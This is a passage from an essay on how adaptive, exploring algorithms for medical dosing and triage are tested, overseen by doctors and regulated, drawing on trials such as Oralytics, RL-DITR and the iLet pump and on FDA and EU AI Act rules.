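The Common Rule also requires a plan for monitoring safety data where appropriate. Boards must normally review riskier research at least once a year and can suspend it after unexpected serious harm, so approval to explore is temporary unless the board keeps renewing it.

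### Today's participants and tomorrow's patients

Stopping early protects the people in a trial, but it can leave too little evidence for everyone else. In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns with severe breathing failure. They used a rule much like a bandit algorithm:

1. An imaginary urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
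2. For each infant, the researchers draw a ball to choose the treatment, then put it back.
3. If the infant survives, they add a ball for that treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, so the next infant had three-to-one odds of being assigned to ECMO. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. The rule served these infants well, but many doctors were not convinced by a comparison group of one. A more balanced trial in 1985 might not have settled the question either. A British trial published in 1996 randomised 185 newborns at even odds. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care.

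The three-dose clinic faces the same trade-off. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in benefit between the low and medium doses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about 330 patients if it splits them evenly between the two. About 25 fewer of them benefit than if all had taken the medium dose. If it gives 95 per cent of patients the medium dose and the rest the low dose, it needs about 1,800 patients, but only about 14 fewer benefit.

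If the clinic wrongly favours the low dose and gives it to 95 per cent of patients, about 240 people miss the benefit of the better dose before the trial ends. The clinic would have to be about 95 per cent sure of its favourite for the uneven split to do less harm on average than an even one. An algorithm that adjusted the split as results came in would correct the mistake sooner, but the example shows why an even split can be in participants' interest when nobody knows which dose is better.

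Gazi and colleagues describe a compromise in HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. In the first trial, the app sent suggestions with fixed probabilities to gather data. Later trials added a learning algorithm that adjusted the probabilities to help current users but kept them from getting too close to zero or one. This limit probably made the suggestions a little less effective in the short term, but it produced better data for designing the next version.

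### How Oralytics got approval

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, shows how a team can put an exploring algorithm through ordinary trial procedures. Because the NIH funded the trial, the team had to register it in advance, including the algorithm. Trella and colleagues explain that changing the algorithm partway through would have made it hard for other scientists to know exactly what participants had received. They therefore registered a fixed rule for updating the algorithm's estimates every Sunday, and intervened as little as possible. Fixing the rule largely solves the problem of reviewing an experiment whose odds nobody can know in advance.

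The main trial had 79 participants and followed a pilot with ten people. The algorithm made 140 decisions for each participant, or about 11,000 in total. It pooled everyone's data, so one person's brushing affected the prompts that others received later. An engineering fault made the data for seven participants unusable.

The team prepared three fallbacks:

- **A phone can't get a new schedule.** It uses the last one it received. The software sends a 70-day schedule every morning for this purpose.
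- **The software can't create a schedule.** It chooses at random, with a 50 per cent chance of a prompt each time.
- **The data are missing or malformed.** The software stores what it has but leaves it out of the weekly update.

The trial needed all three. In January 2024, for example, the learning service went down for two days, and 24 participants' phones kept using their old schedules.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) adds that staff checked every day how many prompts each participant had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low. The team also kept some randomness in the algorithm so that the data would be useful after the trial.

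Toothbrushing prompts carry far less risk than drug doses, so a fallback that is harmless for prompts could be deadly for doses. A heparin pump that lost its data must not choose the next dose at random. It would need a safe fixed rate, or an alarm that brings a nurse. Trella and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they say that when an action such as giving a drug may have side effects, the participant's current state should restrict which actions are available.

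The algorithm did learn something. To check whether its apparent discoveries were real, the team simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the actual trial. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when people had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when people were already brushing for about 100 seconds and had used the app.

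A third result looked promising but was probably due to chance. The estimated benefit of morning prompts for some poor brushers rose over the course of the trial, but it rose about as much in simulations where those prompts had no effect. A hospital that trusted its learner's estimates could easily mistake such a rise for a real benefit. The analysis doesn't measure how much Oralytics improved brushing overall, which the team left to a separate analysis. They planned a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, for spring 2025, with an algorithm redesigned based on the first phase.

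### What a review board could approve

Ethics boards have little settled guidance for systems like these. In *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) reviewed rules in several countries and found that expectations for evidence remain fragmented. Dosing does have useful precedents, however, including phase I cancer trials and the CURATE.AI trials, which had ethics approval.

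REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, is closer to a permanent learning system because it has no fixed end date. Derek Angus and colleagues (2020) describe its design in *The REMAP-CAP Study*. The trial randomises patients with severe pneumonia among several treatments as part of their hospital care, and at planned intervals it can raise later patients' odds of getting the treatments that are doing better. When the evidence for a treatment passes a preset threshold, that question is settled and the trial can move on to another. Ethics committees in many countries have approved REMAP-CAP, so boards do permit adaptive exploration with drugs in very sick patients.

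These are all formal trials, so one can only infer what a board would allow in a routine dosing service. The precedents suggest that it could approve the three-dose clinic's system under fairly strict conditions. The system would choose only between the low and medium doses, after earlier evidence had shown that both were within the toxicity limit. Patients would consent after learning how the doses differ, and a doctor would choose the dose for anyone who declined. An independent committee would count toxic reactions separately from the algorithm's score, and randomisation would end once one dose was clearly better. The clinic could ask to resume it if, for example, the supplier changed or a new antidote became available. A board would be much less likely to approve permanent exploration with no open question, and it should refuse to let a system look for the limits of a heparin dose by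 exceeding them.

In triage, the five reserved infection tests are easier to approve. The Common Rule doesn't count surveillance as research if a public health authority authorises it and it is necessary to investigate something like an outbreak. Otherwise, a review board might find that an extra swab carries minimal risk and waive consent, but it would also have to consider the patients who lose a test. Eva, the Greek border system, is the closest precedent, although a government ran it in an emergency and outside US rules.

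Exploring with hospital alerts is harder to justify, and again we can only infer whether an ethics board would approve it. A board might let a hospital randomise alerts for patients close to the alarm threshold, as long as doctors could still see those patients' results and act on them.

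## Clinical oversight and device rules for systems that keep changing

An ethics board that approved the three-dose clinic's system would probably want a doctor to confirm every dose. A company that sold the system to other hospitals would also need a device regulator's permission. Both checks could support the claim that nobody would permit exploration, because doctors would reject exploratory doses and regulators would insist that the software not change after their review.

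### What a doctor's approval can stop

A doctor who approves each dose can stop a visibly bad one. Everyone at the clinic knows that the high dose is over the limit, so an attentive doctor would refuse it. An attentive person who sees each dose before the machine gives it would also stop the dangerously large heparin doses in the example from Challen and colleagues.

An experiment is much harder to notice when the dose is acceptable. Suppose a hospital's system recommends the low dose for the 20 per cent of patients who are frail and the medium dose for everyone else. Its makers then turn on exploration, and the system also gives the low dose to 5 per cent of the patients who are not frail, which raises the share of all patients on the low dose from 20 to 24 per cent. Both doses are permitted, and a doctor could defend either for any of these patients.

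A doctor who treats 100 patients a year would see about 24 low doses instead of 20. If it took 28 or more to make the doctor suspicious, the chance of that in a year would be only one in five. Someone with the records of all 1,000 patients could detect the change about nine times in ten, with a rate of false alarms similar to the doctor's, but would need to know the earlier share of low doses.

The software could label exploratory recommendations so that doctors don't approve them in the mistaken belief that each is the system's estimate of the best dose for the patient. Physicians in CURATE.AI's outpatient pilot were reluctant to vary a treatment that was working, and some doctors may likewise refuse nearly every dose labeled exploratory, but the exploration would then stop because a doctor decided against it.

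### Approving too readily

Doctors also approve things they should refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

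Training in AI does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 trained physicians advice from a chatbot on six cases. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the group with sound advice.

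Explanations may not help much either. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of prescribing in which advice influenced doctors equally with or without an explanation.

The mammography and chatbot studies tested diagnosis, and the researchers made the advice wrong on purpose, so the results don't show how often a doctor would approve a wrong dose on a ward. Trials of dosing software usually report how often doctors accepted its advice, whether or not it was right. In a recent trial of insulin software, described below, physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The advice may have been excellent, or the physicians may have stopped checking it closely, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which.

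A hospital could test whether doctors catch bad doses by occasionally showing them a recommendation that it knows to be wrong, and cancelling it before it reaches the patient. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The hospital's test wouldn't help doctors recognise when an acceptable dose is an experiment.

### When doctors change the dose

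Overrides protect patients, but they can also mislead the software. Suppose doctors replace three in four of the clinic system's high doses with the medium dose, and the software files each outcome under the dose it recommended. The recorded toxicity of the high dose is then

0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.20

That is exactly the clinic's limit, so the forbidden dose would appear to be permitted. Recording both the dose the system recommended and the dose the patient received fixes this.

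Accurate records can still mislead if doctors act on information the software lacks. Suppose half of the patients are frail and have a 0.50 probability of toxicity on the high dose, compared with 0.20 for the others. Doctors veto the high dose for every frail patient. The records show a toxicity rate of 0.20 among the people who took it, so a system without data on frailty will classify the dose as safe for everyone. Frail patients are then protected only if a doctor vetoes the dose every time.

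Overrides also undo the main advantage of randomising, which is that the probability of each choice is known. If the system picks the low or medium dose at even odds and doctors then change some of its choices, nobody knows the probability that a given patient ended up on the medium dose. Having the doctor mark the acceptable doses for the patient before the system draws from them solves this. The probabilities stay known, and the doctor knows in advance that a draw will take place.

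### Two insulin advisers

RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing program developed in Shanghai, shows how a learning system can explore before it is used on any patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained it on the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its patient model predicts how a person's blood glucose will respond to insulin, and its policy model chooses doses and tests them on the patient model.

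The policy model learned by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

The loss L₁ favours doses that doctors had given with good results. L₂ favours doses that did well on the simulated patient, so the program can find doses that doctors did not use. L₃ penalises doses that differ from what the doctor gave, which keeps the program from going far from doctors' practice. The scoring also gave the lowest mark to any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), the level at which hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, begins.

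On records from another hospital, the simulated patient's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.28 mmol/L, more than a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). A dose that worked well in simulation could therefore work badly in a real patient, which may be why the system needed the pull towards doctors' own doses.

Wang and colleagues then ran a trial with 16 hospital patients in 2022. A doctor could accept or reject each recommendation, and accepted 90 per cent. Treatment lasted up to five days. Between the first day and the last, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. Time below the range stayed at just over 1 per cent, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

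The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. When the team calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians' own insulin adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, which is also how much it fell in the trial.

Wang and colleagues call the program version 1.0 and describe no updates to it during the trial, though they don't explicitly say it was locked. Its recommendations changed daily because the patients' readings changed, which doesn't require the program itself to change. The published method looks several doses ahead and recommends the sequence with the highest predicted value, so on the ward it acts greedily rather than exploring.

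A larger trial of a similar program, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), randomised 149 people with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, 75 of them had their insulin adjusted on the program's advice, with a physician confirming each recommendation. For the other 74, senior physicians with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, but the physicians did not use its data to make decisions.

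| Outcome | Program | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range (70–180 mg/dL) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia (below 40 mg/dL or needing help) | 0 | 0 |

The trial tested whether the program was at most 6 percentage points worse on time in range. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the program passed. The safety evidence is weaker, because even with no severe episodes among 75 people, the true rate could be as high as 4 per cent over five days.

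The trial's main article doesn't state whether the algorithm was fixed. It also doesn't identify the program as RL-DITR, although several researchers worked on both studies. Neither trial tested exploration on patients or showed that a dosing program stays safe while it learns.

### A pump that adapts to its user

The iLet, an insulin pump from Beta Bionics, keeps learning from the person who wears it. The FDA cleared its dosing software in May 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. In its summary, published with the clearance (FDA, 2023), the company says that the software's algorithms adapt continually "to enable lifelong adaptive learning".

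No doctor approves the individual doses. The user enters a body weight at the start and announces meals as "usual", "more" or "less". From then on, the software chooses a dose every five minutes. Three parts of it adapt, according to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians:

- **Background insulin.** The software learns a baseline dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day.
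- **Corrections.** If the user seems to need less insulin than before, the same glucose reading gradually leads to a smaller dose, and if more, to a larger one.
- **Meals.** The software tracks how much insulin the user needed in the four hours after earlier breakfasts, lunches and dinners, and aims to give 75 per cent of that amount when the user announces the next one.

If a usual breakfast has been taking eight units in all, for example, the iLet's software aims for a meal dose of six units and leaves the rest to corrections. It adds to its record of a meal only if glucose was no more than 80 mg/dL above the target both at the start and four hours later. A higher reading could mean the infusion tube had failed, in which case the software would be learning from insulin that never reached the body. When the glucose sensor is offline and the user enters readings by hand, the software stops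 adapting unless it has at least 70 readings in 24 hours.

Fixed limits restrict what the learning can do. Background and correction insulin together can't exceed three units at any five-minute step while the sensor is working. Meal doses can't exceed 24 units. After a reading below 60 mg/dL, the software gives no correction doses for an hour.

These limits can also leave a patient undertreated. In the main trial, the pump gave two children the most insulin its algorithms allowed, but their glucose stayed high for so long that they were also prescribed a long-acting insulin.

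That trial, reported in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022), compared the iLet with usual care for 13 weeks. In the trial, 219 people used the pump and 107 kept their own method of taking insulin, along with a glucose sensor. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent without it. People using the iLet also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range.

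Severe hypoglycaemia, in which a person is too confused to treat themselves, occurred ten times with the iLet and three times with usual care. The iLet group was larger, so the rates were closer, at 17.7 and 10.8 episodes per 100 person-years. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Russell and colleagues recorded no diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The FDA's summary covers all 440 participants, including 114 who used a faster insulin, and lists two cases, both after infusion sets failed.

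The comparison was with usual care, not a frozen iLet, so it can't show how much the adaptation contributed. The word "lifelong" also has little evidence behind it. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials, each lasting 13 weeks.

The clinicians' guide does not describe the iLet giving any doses as tests. The pump changes doses according to the user's apparent need for insulin, so it seems to update without exploring. It can learn this way because it gets a new glucose reading every five minutes, more insulin always lowers glucose, and meals, sleep and exercise vary the doses without any deliberate experiment. The three-dose clinic, by contrast, gets one yes-or-no result per patient and learns nothing about a dose that nobody takes.

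Like the iLet, Medtronic's 780G pump has adaptive learning, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of such systems. Regulators in the United States and Europe have authorised the 780G, so they accept dosing devices that change with use, even when no doctor approves each dose. Authorising a device that explores would be a further step, and the iLet is not a precedent for it.

### The American rules

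The iLet's adaptation is part of the product that the FDA cleared, so the pump doesn't need new permission each time it adjusts to its user. A change to the product itself may need a new application. Beta Bionics submitted another application for the dosing software in July 2023, and the FDA cleared it eight weeks later.

To avoid repeated applications, a company can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes changes that the company may make later without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

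1. **A description of the changes.** The company lists specific modifications, such as retraining to improve accuracy or accepting data from a new sensor. The device must keep its intended use.
2. **A protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and what the new version must achieve.
3. **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

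The guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that people review and install. The company has to state which kind it plans, and whether all copies of the device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan will generally need a new application.

The clinic's manufacturer could use such a plan to re-estimate the doses every three months. Its protocol might require the upper bound on toxicity for each new version to be at or below 0.20, with the old version staying in use if the new one fails. This would suit a greedy system that updates in batches, with the approval tests discussed earlier.

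Rules for software changes don't clearly cover exploration, because a dose chosen to gather data isn't a change to the software. The manufacturer would have to describe the randomisation in its original application and show that the device is safe and effective with it. If the randomisation is meant to find out how well the device works, the FDA may also treat it as a clinical investigation, which would involve ethics review.

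Some software that only advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation. To be exempt, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or certain signals. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this clinical decision support software to be more lenient when the software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA had previously treated such software as a device.

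An exploring system would struggle to qualify for the exemption. If it picks the low dose at random, that random choice is the actual basis for the recommendation, and a doctor who sees only a list of clinical reasons can't review it. The exemption also removes the FDA's check on later updates, leaving much of the protection to doctors, who may be approving advice too readily.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It is not policy and doesn't change any of these rules.

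### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act deals with learning after release more directly. Three of its provisions matter most for dosing and triage.

| Provision | Requirement for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, being aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it |
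| Article 15(4) | If the system keeps learning, its makers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs |
| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker specified in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as one |

Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve every dose. A pump with fixed limits, alarms and a way to switch it off could comply. Article 15(4) addresses the kind of feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated, in which alerts prevent deaths and the retrained model then underestimates the risk. Exploration could help a maker comply, because randomised choices show what happens when the system departs from its usual advice.

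Like the American change control plan, Article 43(4) lets a system keep learning as long as the maker has described in advance how the system and its performance may change. A fixed rule for weekly updates, like the one in Oralytics, would be easier to describe than the system it will have produced after two years. The maker would probably need to set limits on performance as well as publish the rule.

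These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by name, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A medical device counts as high-risk only if an independent body has to assess it, but most software that recommends treatment needs this assessment.

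In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a group of products to which most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly. Whether or not the proposal is adopted, the medical device rules will still apply, and they already require a maker to have significant changes assessed.

Both sets of rules deal much more with how software changes after release than with whether it picks some doses in order to learn. Neither contains a general ban on exploration or a ready-made route to approving it. The iLet's documents suggest that this one authorised device doesn't explore, but they don't show whether a regulator has allowed exploration in another dosing or triage device.

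### Should medical AI be frozen at all?

Raz and colleagues report that companies often switch off a system's ability to learn when they deploy it, so that they don't need the FDA's approval again. The cost of reassessment then discourages them from retraining it later.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes replacing this approach with "dynamic deployment", in which a hospital treats release as a continuation of training. The system keeps learning from patient outcomes, expert reviews and user feedback, while the hospital continuously monitors its results. The paper focuses mainly on large language models, and it counts the model, users, screens and workflow as parts of the system.

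Their list of feedback sources includes A/B testing, in which a hospital randomly gives people one of two versions and compares the results. A/B testing is exploration whenever current estimates favour one version. The proposal therefore goes further than Behdin and colleagues' proposal, which covers only updating.

The strongest part of their argument is that a system can change even when its model is frozen. Before the 16-patient trial of RL-DITR, for example, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its treatment plans, then repeated the review after at least two weeks of working with it. They adopted 77.5 per cent of the plans the second time, a good deal more than the first. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. The doctors' behaviour changed even though nobody reports changing the software, and a hospital that monitored only the software would have missed the change.

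Freezing a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone tested it properly. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a study that found over 40 per cent of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices lacked clinical validation data. A hospital that tracks outcomes continuously could discover problems that a single test before release would miss.

The main objection is that it's hard to run a trial of something that keeps changing. Ying and colleagues took about 49 weeks to recruit their patients. If their program had been updated every week, only one or two of the 75 patients who used it would have started on each version. The trial could still have tested the rule for updating, as Oralytics did, but a rule that worked for a year may later produce a version unlike any that patients used in the trial.

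Rosenthal and colleagues reply that a hospital doesn't need to work out what each part of the system contributes, as long as it measures the results that matter to patients. Those results can reveal a problem, but they aren't enough to show how to fix it. If toxic reactions rise after a month in which the model, the screen and the doctors' habits all changed, the hospital needs to know which change to reverse. A frozen version at least gives it something to go back to.

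Continuous monitoring also can't show that an unused option has become the best one, just as the three-dose clinic's records can't show this about a dose nobody takes.

The proposal's main precedent also gives it only limited support. Rosenthal and colleagues point to the continual reassessment method, which has adjusted doses in early cancer trials for over 30 years. Those trials are small, end on a planned date and have patients' consent and independent oversight, whereas a deployed system may run for years in ordinary care. The method also aims for a target level of toxicity instead of staying below a limit, which is largely why it overdosed so many simulated patients in the study by Shen and colleagues.

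Freezing a system also has drawbacks, which Raz and colleagues illustrate with ChestLink, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. In 2022, it became the first fully autonomous medical AI to receive European certification, but it may report on its own only when the X-ray is normal. This restriction keeps it away from the cases where a mistake is most likely to harm someone, which are also the cases it could learn most from. Raz and colleagues argue that letting it learn from all cases under clinicians' supervision would have shown how the benefits compare with the risks.

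In the hospitals studied, doctors ended up testing frozen products informally. They worked out for themselves where a system was reliable and where it raised too many alarms, then used it selectively. This is also a kind of experiment, but it has no protocol and usually no record of the results.

Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continued learning may outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses such as surgical robotics, and in fully autonomous systems. The exception for autonomous systems may be too broad, since the iLet doses people without supervision and adapts within tight limits. But the iLet learns one person's insulin needs from hundreds of readings a day. A system that randomised drug doses across a hospital would get far less feedback on each decision. Its A/B tests would need the consent and independent monitoring of a clinical trial, though such tests might be harmless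 for a note-writing assistant.
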